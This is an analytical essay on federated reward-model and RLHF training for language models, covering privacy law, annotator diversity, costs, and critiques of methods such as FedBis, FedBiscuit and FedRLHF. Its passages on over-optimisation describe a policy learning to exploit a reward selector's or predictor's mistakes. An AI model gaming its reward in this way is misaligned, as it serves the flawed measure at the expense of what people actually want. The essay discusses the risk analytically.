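Training on distributed data is slower and makes quality control harder, but Jiang and colleagues give three reasons for it in their position paper: privacy law makes pooling risky, central annotation favours a narrow part of the world's population, and central collection will cost too much as AI systems spread to more languages and professions. They conclude that distributed training is necessary, not just useful. The legal argument is the strongest of the three, but it depends heavily on whose data is involved and what those people agreed to.

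### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers preference data that relate to an identifiable person. A click on one of two answers usually reveals little by itself, but developers often store it with an account number and the prompt, which may describe an illness or a quarrel with an employer. Some clicks are also revealing in themselves. In one example from the position paper, a citizen rates a model's political commentary, and a record of those ratings would show the person's political opinions.

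Jiang and colleagues rely mainly on two principles in Article 5. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for a stated purpose and not later use them in a way that conflicts with it. A clinic that gathered ratings to fix its own chatbot can't assume that a vendor may train a general model on them. Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires. Training a reward model requires the prompt and both responses, so minimisation mostly rules out extras such as names and old conversations.

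Neither principle depends on where training takes place. The GDPR counts any use of personal data as processing, including training on a hospital's own computer, so a federation also needs a compatible purpose. A federation does avoid giving the raw records to another organisation or exporting them. Exports from the European Economic Area need a legal mechanism, such as an official finding that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses. Jiang and colleagues overlook purpose when they call federated training with privacy protections "architecturally compliant". They also concede that compliance depends on consent, de-identification, contracts and jurisdiction, which is difficult to reconcile with calling distribution a legal necessity.

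Their claim that the EU AI Act is among the laws that increasingly restrict or prohibit sending preference data to a central server is even weaker. The Act sets data-quality duties for high-risk systems, but it contains no general ban on central storage. The summary they cite dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act.

A developer also needs one of six lawful grounds for using personal data, which include consent and legitimate interest. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* sets out three conditions for legitimate interest. The developer must name a real, lawful and precise interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Processing is necessary only if no suitable alternative would interfere less with those rights. Better federated training would therefore seem to weaken the legal case for pooling,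 because a developer could hardly call central collection necessary if federated training produced an equally good reward model.

### The EU's proposed rule for AI

The law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a new GDPR article on using legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. National governments moved the provision into a non-binding recital in May 2026 and restored it as an article in September. They agreed their joint position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's German news report *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The Parliament and the Council must then negotiate before the amendments can become law.

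Commentators disagree about how much the article would permit. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), claims that it would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights, with no need for consent. But according to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI*, the text specifies that developing or running an AI system is not in itself a legitimate interest. A company would still have to explain why it needs the data and what alternatives it considered. If that reading is right, noyb overstates the change. European Law Blog's narrower worry seems more plausible. The three conditions would survive, but a law that approves of AI development in advance could make regulators more lenient in assessing the other two.

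The article covers the "operation" of AI systems, which according to European Law Blog includes users' prompts and interactions, and so the comparisons people make while using a chatbot. Sensitive data, such as health data and political opinions, have extra protection under Article 9. The governments also want a new exception for sensitive data in AI development. An earlier Council of the EU note proposed limiting this exception to data that turn up incidentally, and the October draft excluded anything people provide to a system in use.

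Jiang and colleagues predict that new regulation will tighten the constraints on collecting preferences centrally. The EU governments' proposal would instead loosen them for ordinary feedback and leave them about as strict for feedback from patients. A patient who describes symptoms to a chatbot and picks the better of two answers has provided health data, so a developer who wanted to pool such comparisons would still need explicit consent or one of the existing exceptions.

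### When data stop being personal

Organisations can also remove identifying details before sharing comparisons. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarises a recent ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that the same records may be personal data for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. A hospital could replace patients' names with codes, keep the key and send the comparisons to a developer. The hospital would still need a lawful ground for sharing them, but the GDPR might not apply to the developer's copy. It would still apply to a contractor that processes the records on the hospital's behalf.

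A federation also can't assume that the updates it sends fall outside the GDPR. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats a trained model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of someone extracting personal data about the people in its training set, either directly from the model or by querying it. Hamburg's regulator had argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data at all. The Board's test concerns models, but a client's update may be harder to treat as anonymous, because it comes from a known sender and may reflect only a few comparisons. Researchers have recovered training examples from such updates.

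### Patients' feedback in the United States

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects identifiable health information that insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors hold. Jiang and colleagues overstate its scope when they write that it governs any preference data collected in healthcare contexts. If someone describes symptoms to a general chatbot whose developer does not work for a provider or insurer, HIPAA does not apply, though other laws may.

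HIPAA gives hospitals several ways to share comparisons. Patients can sign an authorisation. A hospital can also pass records to a contractor under an agreement that limits their use. The agreement may allow the contractor to use them to improve the hospital's own chatbot, but not necessarily the contractor's general product. Finally, the hospital can de-identify the records, after which HIPAA no longer restricts them. To do this, it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and dates more specific than a year, and must not know of any way the remaining details could identify a patient. An expert can instead certify that the risk of identification is very small.

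These rules suit tables better than conversations. A message from "the fire chief's wife" in a named small town identifies her husband without giving his name. The hospital could delete the phrase, but if the two responses differ in how they handle his job, deleting it also removes the reason she preferred one.

### Who the annotators are

Jiang and colleagues claim that English-language, Western and high-income perspectives dominate the preference datasets behind frontier models. They cite two works. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is mainly about text gathered from the web. *NLPositionality* (2023), by Santy and colleagues, is about annotations. Santy and colleagues had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries relabel examples from two datasets, one of hate speech and one about the social acceptability of everyday actions. In the resulting 16,299 annotations, the volunteers who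 agreed most with the original labels tended to be Western, white, university-educated and younger. This is good evidence of a skew in those two datasets, but neither consists of comparisons between a chatbot's answers.

OpenAI surveyed the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, and 19 replied. About three quarters were under 35, and almost 90% had a degree. They were not mainly Western; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. But nationality is a poor guide to whose views reach the model, because the contractors followed OpenAI's instructions on what makes a good answer. A Bangladeshi contractor's labels therefore don't reveal much about what people in Bangladesh want from a chatbot.

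A 2022 survey of 19 people is weak evidence about current practice. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. The claim about frontier models may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

It is also unclear how much a federation would help. Jiang and colleagues imagine a rural hospital in Kenya, a legal clinic in Bangladesh and a community media organisation in Bolivia each contributing preferences while keeping control of their data. Some groups might take part only on those terms, which is a strong argument for federation in their case. But each group would need computers that can train the model, and a federation can only learn from people who already use AI systems. FedAvg also usually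 weights participants by how much data they have, so a clinic with 200 of a federation's 200,000 comparisons would get only 0.1% of the weight. A developer could reach many of the same people by paying them to compare responses.

### Cost and scale

The third argument is that central pipelines grow "super-linearly", meaning that doubling the number of uses more than doubles the data, annotators and organisation they require. Jiang and colleagues give no figures for this. Lambert reports that teams spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on human data, that vendors are short of annotators, and that buyers have to book mathematics and coding specialists weeks ahead. He thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of data never reach a final model. This shows that central collection is expensive and wasteful, but not that each comparison costs more as the total grows.

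A federation doesn't save the annotators' time, either. A radiologist takes just as long to compare two answers whether or not the result leaves the hospital. Comparisons take little extra time when people make them as part of their ordinary work, but developers can collect those centrally too.

Sending the data also uses less bandwidth than sending model updates. If a prompt and two responses take up 4 kilobytes, 20,000 comparisons come to 80 megabytes, uploaded once. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a LoRA update for a 7-billion-parameter model is about 670 megabytes, so over 50 rounds each client would upload 33.5 gigabytes, more than 400 times the size of the whole dataset. Elsewhere they say that LoRA at the same rank shrinks the update about 2,000 times, which would make it only 14 megabytes. The two figures are inconsistent, but even the smaller one adds up to 700 megabytes per client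 over 50 rounds. Hospitals and firms with fast connections could handle either, as Jiang and colleagues argue, but neither figure is a reason to prefer a federation.

### Consumer feedback and AI judges

Large developers already collect comparisons from their users. Lambert gives the example of ChatGPT, which shows a user two answers and asks them to choose one. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each prompt and trains its models on users' choices.

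Companies' terms limit which user data they can train on. In August 2025 Anthropic asked people on its consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their new chats, which it would keep for up to five years if they agreed. The change did not apply to business customers. OpenAI had stopped training on API customers' data by default in March 2023. Developers can therefore pool consumer feedback fairly easily, but hospitals and law firms tend to be business customers, whose data such terms exclude. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people whose details appear in their prompts.

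AI feedback reduces the need for human comparisons by having a language model, often following written principles, choose the better of two responses. Lee and colleagues at Google tested this on summarisation in *RLAIF* (2023). Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, against 73% when the training comparisons came from people. Lambert reports that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, though nobody outside the leading companies knows what mixture those companies use.

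Most readers can judge a summary of a forum post, so summarisation is a favourable test for an AI judge. A particular hospital, however, may avoid a drug because its pharmacy often runs out. An AI judge wouldn't have that information, but the hospital could write the rule down for it without revealing anything about patients. Private comparisons are harder to replace when experts can recognise a better answer but can't state the rule they are using.

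### Where pooling is blocked

Lawyers face one of the firmest barriers to pooling. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) advised that they need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. If the client refuses, the firm can't pool that client's comparisons. Federated training might not solve the problem, because the ABA's concern was that such a tool could reveal one client's information to other people, and a jointly trained model could do that too.

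Pooling is also blocked when patients refuse consent, no other legal exception applies, and de-identification would destroy the content. Rival manufacturers may face no legal obstacle but still refuse to share comparisons that reveal unreleased designs. A federation could suit them if they trust its protections more than a common database.

The barriers to central collection are lower for most other feedback. Paid annotators can agree to central storage in their contracts, and consumers can agree in their settings. Universities and hospitals routinely share research data under negotiated agreements, which can take months. Ten hospitals with the same owner may need only internal approval, and for them the case for a federation depends on whether setting one up would be quicker than getting that approval.

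## Can a reward model be trained without collecting the comparisons?

Clients that can't pool their comparisons could still train a reward model together. Only the reward-model stage uses human comparisons, so a developer can federate that stage and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged, optimising the policy on its own server. The clients then train only the reward model, which can be much smaller than the policy.

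Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, FedBis, in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*. It trains a binary selector instead of a reward model. The selector is a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one.

### How FedBis works

1. Users put their everyday questions to a language model on their own devices. The model writes two responses to each question, and the user picks one.
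2. Each client adds every comparison to its training set twice, once in each order, so that the correct letter is "A" in one copy and "B" in the other. This stops the selector from learning to favour whichever response comes first.
3. The clients train one shared selector with FedAvg, and a few randomly chosen clients take part in each round.
4. After the last round, the server takes prompts of its own and has the policy write several responses to each. The selector then labels every pair of responses to the same prompt. Four responses give six pairs.
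5. The server trains the policy on these labelled pairs with DPO.

The clients minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the selector assigns to the correct letter. Like the reward-model loss, this loss is averaged over comparisons, so FedAvg can minimise it, with the usual error when clients disagree and take several local steps.

### Why a selector is cheaper to train

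A reward model scores the two responses in separate passes, but its loss depends on the difference between the scores. The client therefore has to keep the intermediate results of both passes in memory until it has computed the loss and worked backwards through each pass. A selector processes both responses in a single pass, so it processes the prompt only once. If the prompt is 300 tokens (word fragments) long and each response is 100, the client stores results for 800 tokens with a reward model (two passes of 400) and 500 with a selector.

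FedBis saves memory more than time. It uses each comparison in both orders, so the selector processes 1,000 tokens per comparison in total. Wu and colleagues base their argument on the structure of the computation and don't report measured times or memory use. A client short of memory could still train an ordinary reward model by scoring both responses first, keeping only the two scores, and then repeating each pass separately to compute its gradient. That would take longer, but a phone without enough memory for the standard procedure might still be able to train a reward model.

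Selectors also have drawbacks later in the pipeline. To compare 16 responses to one prompt, the server would need 16 scores from a reward model but 120 pairwise choices from a selector. The choices can be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which is impossible with scores. PPO needs a score for each response, so a selector suits DPO better. However, a choice has no arbitrary zero point, unlike a score, so the server can combine choices from separately trained selectors without first putting them on a common scale.

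### FedBiscuit

FedBiscuit, the second method in the paper, takes advantage of this by training several selectors and letting them vote. Wu and colleagues designed it to address two weaknesses of FedBis: clients with different preferences pull a single selector in different directions, and a policy can learn to exploit a single selector's mistakes. With $U$ selectors $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_U$, the objective is

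$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_U}\ \sum_m p_m \min_u F_m(\phi_u)$$

where $F_m(\phi_u)$ is client $m$'s average loss under selector $u$, and $p_m$ is the client's weight. The inner minimum means that only the selector that fits a client best counts towards that client's loss. Two further conditions apply. The number of selectors must be odd, so that votes can't tie, and the groups of clients that train them may differ in size by at most one.

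Training begins with a warm-up. All the selectors start as copies of one pretrained model, and the server trains each in turn with randomly drawn clients. At this stage the selectors differ only because different clients trained them.

The server then sends every selector to every client. Each client reports each selector's loss on its held-out comparisons, and the server assigns the client to the selector with the lowest loss. If too many clients share the same best selector, the server caps that group and moves the rest to selectors that fit them less well. With 53 clients and three selectors, the groups have 18, 18 and 17 members. Each group trains its selector for a fixed number of rounds before the server collects new losses and regroups the clients. When training ends, the server generates pairs of responses and uses the selectors' majority vote to choose the preferred response in each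 pair for DPO.

Regrouping adds communication. In the paper's summarisation experiment, it happened every 50 rounds, or seven times in the 350 rounds after the warm-up. Sending three selectors to 53 clients seven times takes 1,113 downloads, on top of 2,500 for ordinary training. Each download is small because the selectors are LoRA adapters on a shared base model, but all the clients have to be available each time.

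Equal groups prevent a selector from going untrained or fitting only a few clients, but real preferences rarely divide evenly. Suppose 45 of the 53 clients prefer short answers and eight prefer long ones. Even if the server puts all eight in the same group, at least nine clients who prefer short answers must join them. The majority would then probably determine all three selectors, and the vote would not help the minority. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that FedBiscuit reduces its selectors to one consensus and so fails to represent individual users.

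### Results on summaries and questions

Wu and colleagues built two tests from public data. For summarisation, they used 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and treated each of the 53 paid labellers as a client. Each labeller had made between one and 12,985 comparisons. They trained the selectors for 500 rounds, with five clients per round and 30 local steps each. Another language model, Auto-J, compared the final policy's summaries with human-written ones for 6,553 posts. The table gives the share of the policy's summaries that Auto-J judged better than the human ones.

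| Method | Selector | Gemma-2B policy | LLaMA-2-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| FedAvg on the policy itself | None | 28.7% | 28.2% |
| Federated DPO | None | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis | Qwen-2, 0.5B | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| FedBis | Gemma, 2B | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| FedBis | LLaMA-2, 7B | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | Qwen-2, 0.5B | 78.5% | 83.3% |
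| FedBiscuit, three selectors | Gemma, 2B | 83.8% | 91.3% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | LLaMA-2, 7B | 81.9% | 90.8% |

Every version of FedBis and FedBiscuit in the table beat the starting model by more than six percentage points. Their lead over federated DPO is harder to interpret, because the methods train the policy on different text. Federated DPO used the responses in the clients' comparisons, which came from other writers or models, while FedBis used new responses from the policy itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that this difference explains much of FedBis's advantage. If so, part of the gain would appear with any reasonable judge, including an AI judge never trained on the clients' comparisons.

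With the Gemma policy, FedBis did better with the smallest selector than with one 14 times its size, which is also puzzling. The summarisation results include no estimate of how much they vary between training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

FedBis also beat FedBiscuit with two of the three selector models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the labellers' regular meetings to agree on standards, which left few differences for separate selectors to capture. FedBiscuit may also have done worse because it divided the same 500 rounds between its three selectors. Each received about 830 local updates from clients, while FedBis's single selector received 2,500. FedBiscuit's averaging rule also takes smaller steps. If two of the 53 clients update a selector in a round and all clients have equal weight, the new selector is 96% the old one and 4% the average of the two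 updates. Neither explanation accounts for FedBiscuit's better results with the Gemma selectors.

The second test used 260,814 comparisons of answers to Reddit questions, divided among 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. GPT-4 Turbo compared the final policy's answers to 805 general instructions with GPT-4's, adjusting for length. The Gemma policy's win rate rose from 2.4% to 3.3% with federated DPO, 4.0% with FedBiscuit and 4.6% with FedBis. The LLaMA policy's win rate rose from 4.8% to 5.3% with FedBis and 5.6% with FedBiscuit, but the estimates have margins of 0.3 to 0.4 points either way. The improvement is clear for Gemma and uncertain for LLaMA, and there is only weak evidence that FedBiscuit works better than FedBis for questions.

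This test doesn't measure how well either method handles conflicting preferences. Each comparison recorded which answer got more likes from Reddit's readers, and Wu and colleagues divided the comparisons between clients by topic. One client might have had mostly cooking questions and another mostly legal questions, but no client represented a particular person's taste.

### Comparisons with pooled training

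The FedBis experiments show improvements over the starting model and other federated methods. They don't include a selector trained on all the comparisons together, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by leaving the data with the clients.

Kim, Cho and colleagues made that comparison for an ordinary reward model, using Qwen2-0.5B and 40 simulated clients. They divided the clients equally into four groups with opposite tastes in style. For example, one group preferred elementary, humorous answers and another preferred PhD-level answers without humour. After 200 rounds, the federated model predicted 50.40% of held-out preferences correctly, and the model trained on pooled data predicted 50.45%. This is little evidence for federated training, because guessing would do about as well. The clients were evenly split on each question, so no single model could satisfy everyone. Kim, Cho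 and colleagues mainly wanted a starting point for personalised reward models, and the federated model did much better for that purpose.

### Learning how groups answer

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares federated with central training for a model that learns the preferences of groups instead of individuals. The data come from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, which give each group's distribution of answers to each multiple-choice question, for example 60% to 40% between two options. The model is a small transformer that reads some questions with a group's answers and predicts the group's answers to other questions. Each group acts as one client in FedAvg.

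Srewa and colleagues trained on 60% of the groups and tested on the rest. They report that PluralLLM converged 46% faster than central training and scored about 4% higher at predicting the new groups' answers, averaged over four runs. The 46% figure comes from comparing 634 federated rounds with 1,180 central epochs (passes over the training groups), but each federated round contained six local epochs. By that count, each group went through 3,804 epochs in the federated version, more than three times as many as in the central one.

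The accuracy gain may also depend on the central version having updated the predictor on one group after another, which could have given the most recent groups too much influence. Averaging removes that problem, but so would mixing the groups in each central batch. The experiment is good evidence that averaging need not harm a predictor of this kind, but weaker evidence that it improves one.

PluralLLM still requires somebody to gather all the answers from a group before that group can act as a client, so it doesn't avoid collecting data from individuals. The experiment didn't use the predictor to train a language model, but the same team did so in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). In that paper, each country in the survey acts as a group. At each step, the server has Gemma-2B-it answer survey questions and sends the answers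 to the groups, whose predictors turn them into rewards. The server then combines the rewards and uses them to update Gemma-2B-it with PPO.

This arrangement scores the policy's current output without collecting new human judgements. *APPA*, a 2026 paper that uses the same design, keeps the predictors frozen throughout. The 2025 evaluation also used the predictors' rewards to measure success, so a policy that had learned to exploit the predictors' mistakes would have appeared to match the groups' preferences well.

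Clients can also send scores from reward models they have trained separately. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), each client trains a reward model for images and text, and the clients jointly train a router that picks the most suitable reward model for each input. Before sending scores to the server, each client subtracts its model's average score and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction corrects for the arbitrary zero point, at least on average, but the division hides how strong each client's preferences are.

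### Learning rewards from demonstrations

Clients may have recordings of skilled behaviour but no comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from such recordings by looking for one that would explain what the expert did. Jiang, Hong and colleagues developed a federated version, F-ML-IRL, in *Recovering Reward Functions from Distributed Expert Demonstrations via Bi-level Maximum-likelihood Optimization*. Unlike T-REX, it doesn't need the recordings to be ranked, which helps when the data are distributed because someone would have to see two clients' recordings to rank them against each other.

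F-ML-IRL looks for the reward that makes the experts' actions most probable under the policy that is best for that reward. The gradient for client $i$ is

$$\nabla \ell_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim \mathcal{D}_i}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below one that gives later steps less weight. The first term raises the reward for what the client's expert did. The second lowers the reward for what the policy does. The two cancel when expert and policy behave alike as far as the reward function can tell.

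Because of the second term, the clients can't leave policy training to the server, as they do in FedBis. Every time the reward changes, a client has to update its policy and run it to produce new trajectories, so it needs a simulator or some other safe place to act. After five such steps, the clients send the server the parameters of the reward function and of a network that estimates the long-term value of each action. The server averages each set separately. When Jiang, Hong and colleagues averaged only one of the two, performance fell in both tasks they tried.

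The main experiments covered five simulated robot tasks, with three or five clients and a single demonstration per client, either 200 or 1,000 steps long. The demonstrators were trained agents of varying skill. F-ML-IRL earned the highest reward in 12 of the 20 combinations of task and setting. The rival methods were trained separately on each client's data and their results averaged, although the paper calls them centralised. Clients therefore often benefited from working together, but these experiments didn't test whether they do as well as they would with pooled data.

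The appendix compares F-ML-IRL with the same method trained on all the demonstrations together. F-ML-IRL did better in ten of the 20 settings, by at most 4.5%. It did worse in all eight settings of two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, by between 3% and 13%. With three random seeds per result, many of the small differences could be due to chance, but the consistent losses in those two tasks suggest that distributing the data worsens performance there.

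The method also assumes that one reward explains every client's behaviour. The demonstrators differed in skill but all had the same goal, such as running forwards. Two surgeons who make different trade-offs between speed and caution would violate this assumption, and the averaged reward might describe neither.

### When the server's prompts differ from the clients'

FedBis keeps users' prompts private by having the server use its own, so the selector learns from one set of prompts and labels responses to another. Suppose hospitals train a selector on answers about drug doses, but the server's prompts are mostly requests for help with emails and computer code. The selector then has to label responses unlike any the hospitals compared, and the policy isn't trained on questions about drug doses, even though the selector was.

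In the question-answering test, the clients' comparisons came from Reddit, and Wu and colleagues gave the server either Reddit questions or prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset for research on safe responses. The unfamiliar prompts didn't obviously worsen the results. With FedBis, the Gemma policy's win rate was 4.6% using SafeRLHF prompts and 3.7% to 3.9% using Reddit questions. However, the SafeRLHF set was about ten times as large, which could have made up for its poorer match to the clients' data.

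The final evaluation also used general instructions instead of the clients' own questions, and a policy can improve on general instructions without learning anything about what its clients need. A more informative test would have each client use prompts it had held back to compare the policy from before training with the one from after, then report only the share of cases in which it preferred the new version. If the results were poor, the clients could describe their typical topics so that the server could write prompts like theirs. The descriptions would reveal something about the clients' work, but much less than the prompts themselves would.

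### Old comparisons and exploitable selectors

The clients' comparisons don't change during FedBis training, and the server labels its pairs only after the selector is trained. DPO then changes how the policy writes, so the selector becomes less suited to judging the policy's output. The summarisation results suggest that a selector can still work despite some mismatch, because the responses in the clients' comparisons already differed from those of the Gemma and LLaMA policies. But those results cover only one cycle of labelling and training.

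For a second cycle, the server could generate new responses and label them with the old selector, which requires no work from the clients but adds no new human judgement. It could instead send the new policy or its responses to the clients, wait for them to make more comparisons, and resume federated training.

Repeated cycles with an old selector also increase the risk of over-optimisation. Wu and colleagues expect FedBiscuit to resist this better, because a response would have to exploit the mistakes of most of its selectors at once. If three selectors are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20%. FedBiscuit's selectors share a base model and start from the same parameters, so they probably have many mistakes in common.

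The experiments don't establish how much voting helps. Wu and colleagues saved the policy after each pass over the labelled pairs and by default reported the best version, which would hide any later decline. To test for over-optimisation, they would have to train well past the best version and check whether people liked the responses less while the selectors favoured them more.

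## Can the policy be optimised where the data are?

In FedBis, the server holds the policy and trains it on its own prompts. If clients ran the reinforcement learning stage instead, a hospital could train the policy on its real questions without sending them anywhere, and its staff could judge answers the current policy had just generated. But each client would have to run computation that developers normally run in a data centre.

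### What one training step requires

With PPO, a client goes through four steps for each batch of prompts.

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt, one token at a time.
2. The reward model scores the finished responses. The reference policy computes the probability it assigns to the same text, which is needed for the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the critic, estimates at each token how well the response will score. The gap between the actual result and this estimate is called the advantage.
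4. The client makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within a limit on how far each probability can move. It also trains the critic to make better estimates.

Optimising the policy takes up to four networks: the policy, a critic, a reward model and a reference policy. A 7-billion-parameter model has 14 GB of weights at 16 bits, so four take up 56 GB. Training the policy and the critic adds 14 GB each for gradients and, in a common setup, another 28 GB each for a more precise copy of the weights and 56 GB each for the Adam optimiser's running averages. Each trained network then takes up 112 GB, and all four networks together take up 252 GB.

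LoRA greatly reduces this. The client can keep one frozen base model and attach separate adapters for the policy, the critic and the reward model. With the adapters switched off, the base model serves as the reference policy. The table assumes each adapter has 40 million parameters.

| Arrangement for a 7-billion-parameter model | Memory |
|---|---|
| Four separate networks, weights only | 56 GB |
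| Four networks, full training of policy and critic | 252 GB |
| One shared base with LoRA adapters | about 15 GB |
| The same with the base compressed to 4 bits | about 5 GB |

These figures leave out the memory needed for temporary results. A typical model of this size stores about half a megabyte per token while generating text, so 16 responses of 400 tokens each, including prompts, need another 3.4 GB. Training then needs more memory for backpropagation, which computes the gradients.

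A phone has perhaps 8 to 16 GB of memory, shared with everything else it runs. A good consumer graphics card has 24 GB, and a data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB. Full training would therefore need at least four H100s, but a hospital with one good graphics card could probably train adapters. A phone might just have room for the compressed version.

Clients can also drop the critic by sampling several responses to each prompt and using their average score in place of the critic's estimate. This method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), saves memory but requires clients to generate more text.

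Generation is slow on small devices because the processor has to read all the weights for each new token. If a phone's memory supplies 60 GB per second, a 4-bit model of 3.5 GB can generate about 17 tokens per second. Asghari and colleagues used 2,048 responses for each policy update. Split among 100 phones, that would be about 20 responses each, which would take four minutes to generate one at a time if each has 200 tokens. The phones would then have to score the responses and train on them, and the server would have to wait for the slowest phone.

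### What the clients have to send

A Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three larger matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. A rank-16 adapter needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 131,072, parameters for each attention matrix and 241,664 for each larger one. The total is 1.25 million per layer and 40 million for the model. At 32 bits per parameter, uploading the adapter once means sending 160 MB, compared with 28 GB for the full model.

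This 175-fold saving lies between the two inconsistent estimates from Jiang and colleagues. Their 670 MB update would be about right for rank 64, while their 2,000-fold saving would require adapting only about one attention matrix per layer.

At one megabyte per second, uploading 160 MB takes under three minutes, and 50 rounds take a little over two hours. Clients that also share a critic adapter would need twice as long. For hospitals and firms, communication is therefore a smaller obstacle than memory and computing time.

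Clients could communicate even less by taking more local steps between rounds, but in reinforcement learning this would also make their training data diverge. Each client's policy learns from responses it generates itself, so as the policies drift apart, the responses do too. Reward-model training avoids this problem because a client's comparisons stay the same however long it trains.

### Personal feedback inside the reward

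Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, proposed a general method for running this stage on clients. Client $k$ computes its reward as

$$R_k(s,a)=R_k^0(s,a)+\lambda H_k(s,a)$$

Here $R_k^0$ is a reward from the task itself, such as a score for fluent text, $H_k$ is feedback from the client's user, and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts. Training follows FedAvg. In each round, a client generates behaviour with the current policy, collects feedback, computes the reward and takes several policy-gradient steps. A client's policy adapts to its own user during local training, but every client starts the next round from the same averaged policy.

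Fan and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. With $T$ rounds and $K$ clients, the expected shortfall in total reward is at most

$$\frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_0)\big)+\frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K}+\frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}$$

The term in brackets is the shortfall at the start of training. $G$ bounds the size of the gradients, $L$ how quickly they change, $\sigma^2$ their noise and $H_{\max}$ the size of the feedback. The constant $\mu$ comes from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the policy is far from optimal. This rules out plateaus and inferior peaks where training could get stuck. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strong for reinforcement learning, and there is little reason to expect a language model to satisfy it.

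More rounds shrink only the part of the bound that depends on the starting point, and more clients shrink the part that depends on gradient size and noise. Neither reduces the part that comes from feedback. To guarantee a smaller shortfall, the theorem requires a smaller $\lambda H_{\max}$, which means giving users less influence. This is odd, because the total reward already includes the feedback, so learning from it should count as success.

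The feedback part of the bound can also be too large to be informative. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, feedback can raise or lower a policy's total reward by at most $10\lambda H_{\max}$. A policy that ignores the users and maximises only the task reward therefore falls short of the optimum by at most $20\lambda H_{\max}$, so it would satisfy the bound whenever $L/\mu$ is 20 or more.

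The proof also drops an error term for the divergence between clients during local training, on the grounds that the learning rate is small. But the theorem sets the learning rate to $1/L$ divided by the number of local steps, and at that rate the term may not be small. Adding clients doesn't shrink it. The theorem therefore only weakly supports letting clients take many local steps.

### Did the federated run really beat the central one?

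Fan and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, to write positive film reviews. They divided 50,000 reviews among five clients and ran PPO for five rounds. A sentiment classifier supplied the feedback, and the fluency reward came from the log-probability of the text. The clients weighted sentiment at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and fluency made up the rest.

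The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68. A central run on the pooled data was slightly ahead at first, but the federated run overtook it after about 1,500 samples and stayed ahead.

It is hard to tell whether this comparison was fair. Fan and colleagues don't report how they tuned the central run or what sentiment weight it used, and the weight affects the reward even when the text is identical. A review that scores 0.9 for sentiment and 0.4 for fluency gets a reward of 0.65 at a weight of 0.5, but only 0.55 at a weight of 0.3. They also ran the experiment with only one random seed, so another run could reverse the order.

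The paper attributes the federated run's lead to the diversity of the clients' data and to averaging, which it says reduced overfitting. The central run had the same data, so diversity can't explain the difference. Averaging might explain it, but testing that would require several runs of each method with equal tuning. For now, the result suggests that federated PPO can work on a small model, not that it is better than central PPO.

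The feedback was also easier to learn from than human feedback would be. The classifier gave consistent scores at no cost, and every client used the same type of classifier, so they agreed on what counts as positive. No client preferred negative reviews, and they differed only in how much being positive mattered. The classifier scored one text at a time, so the policy didn't learn from rankings.

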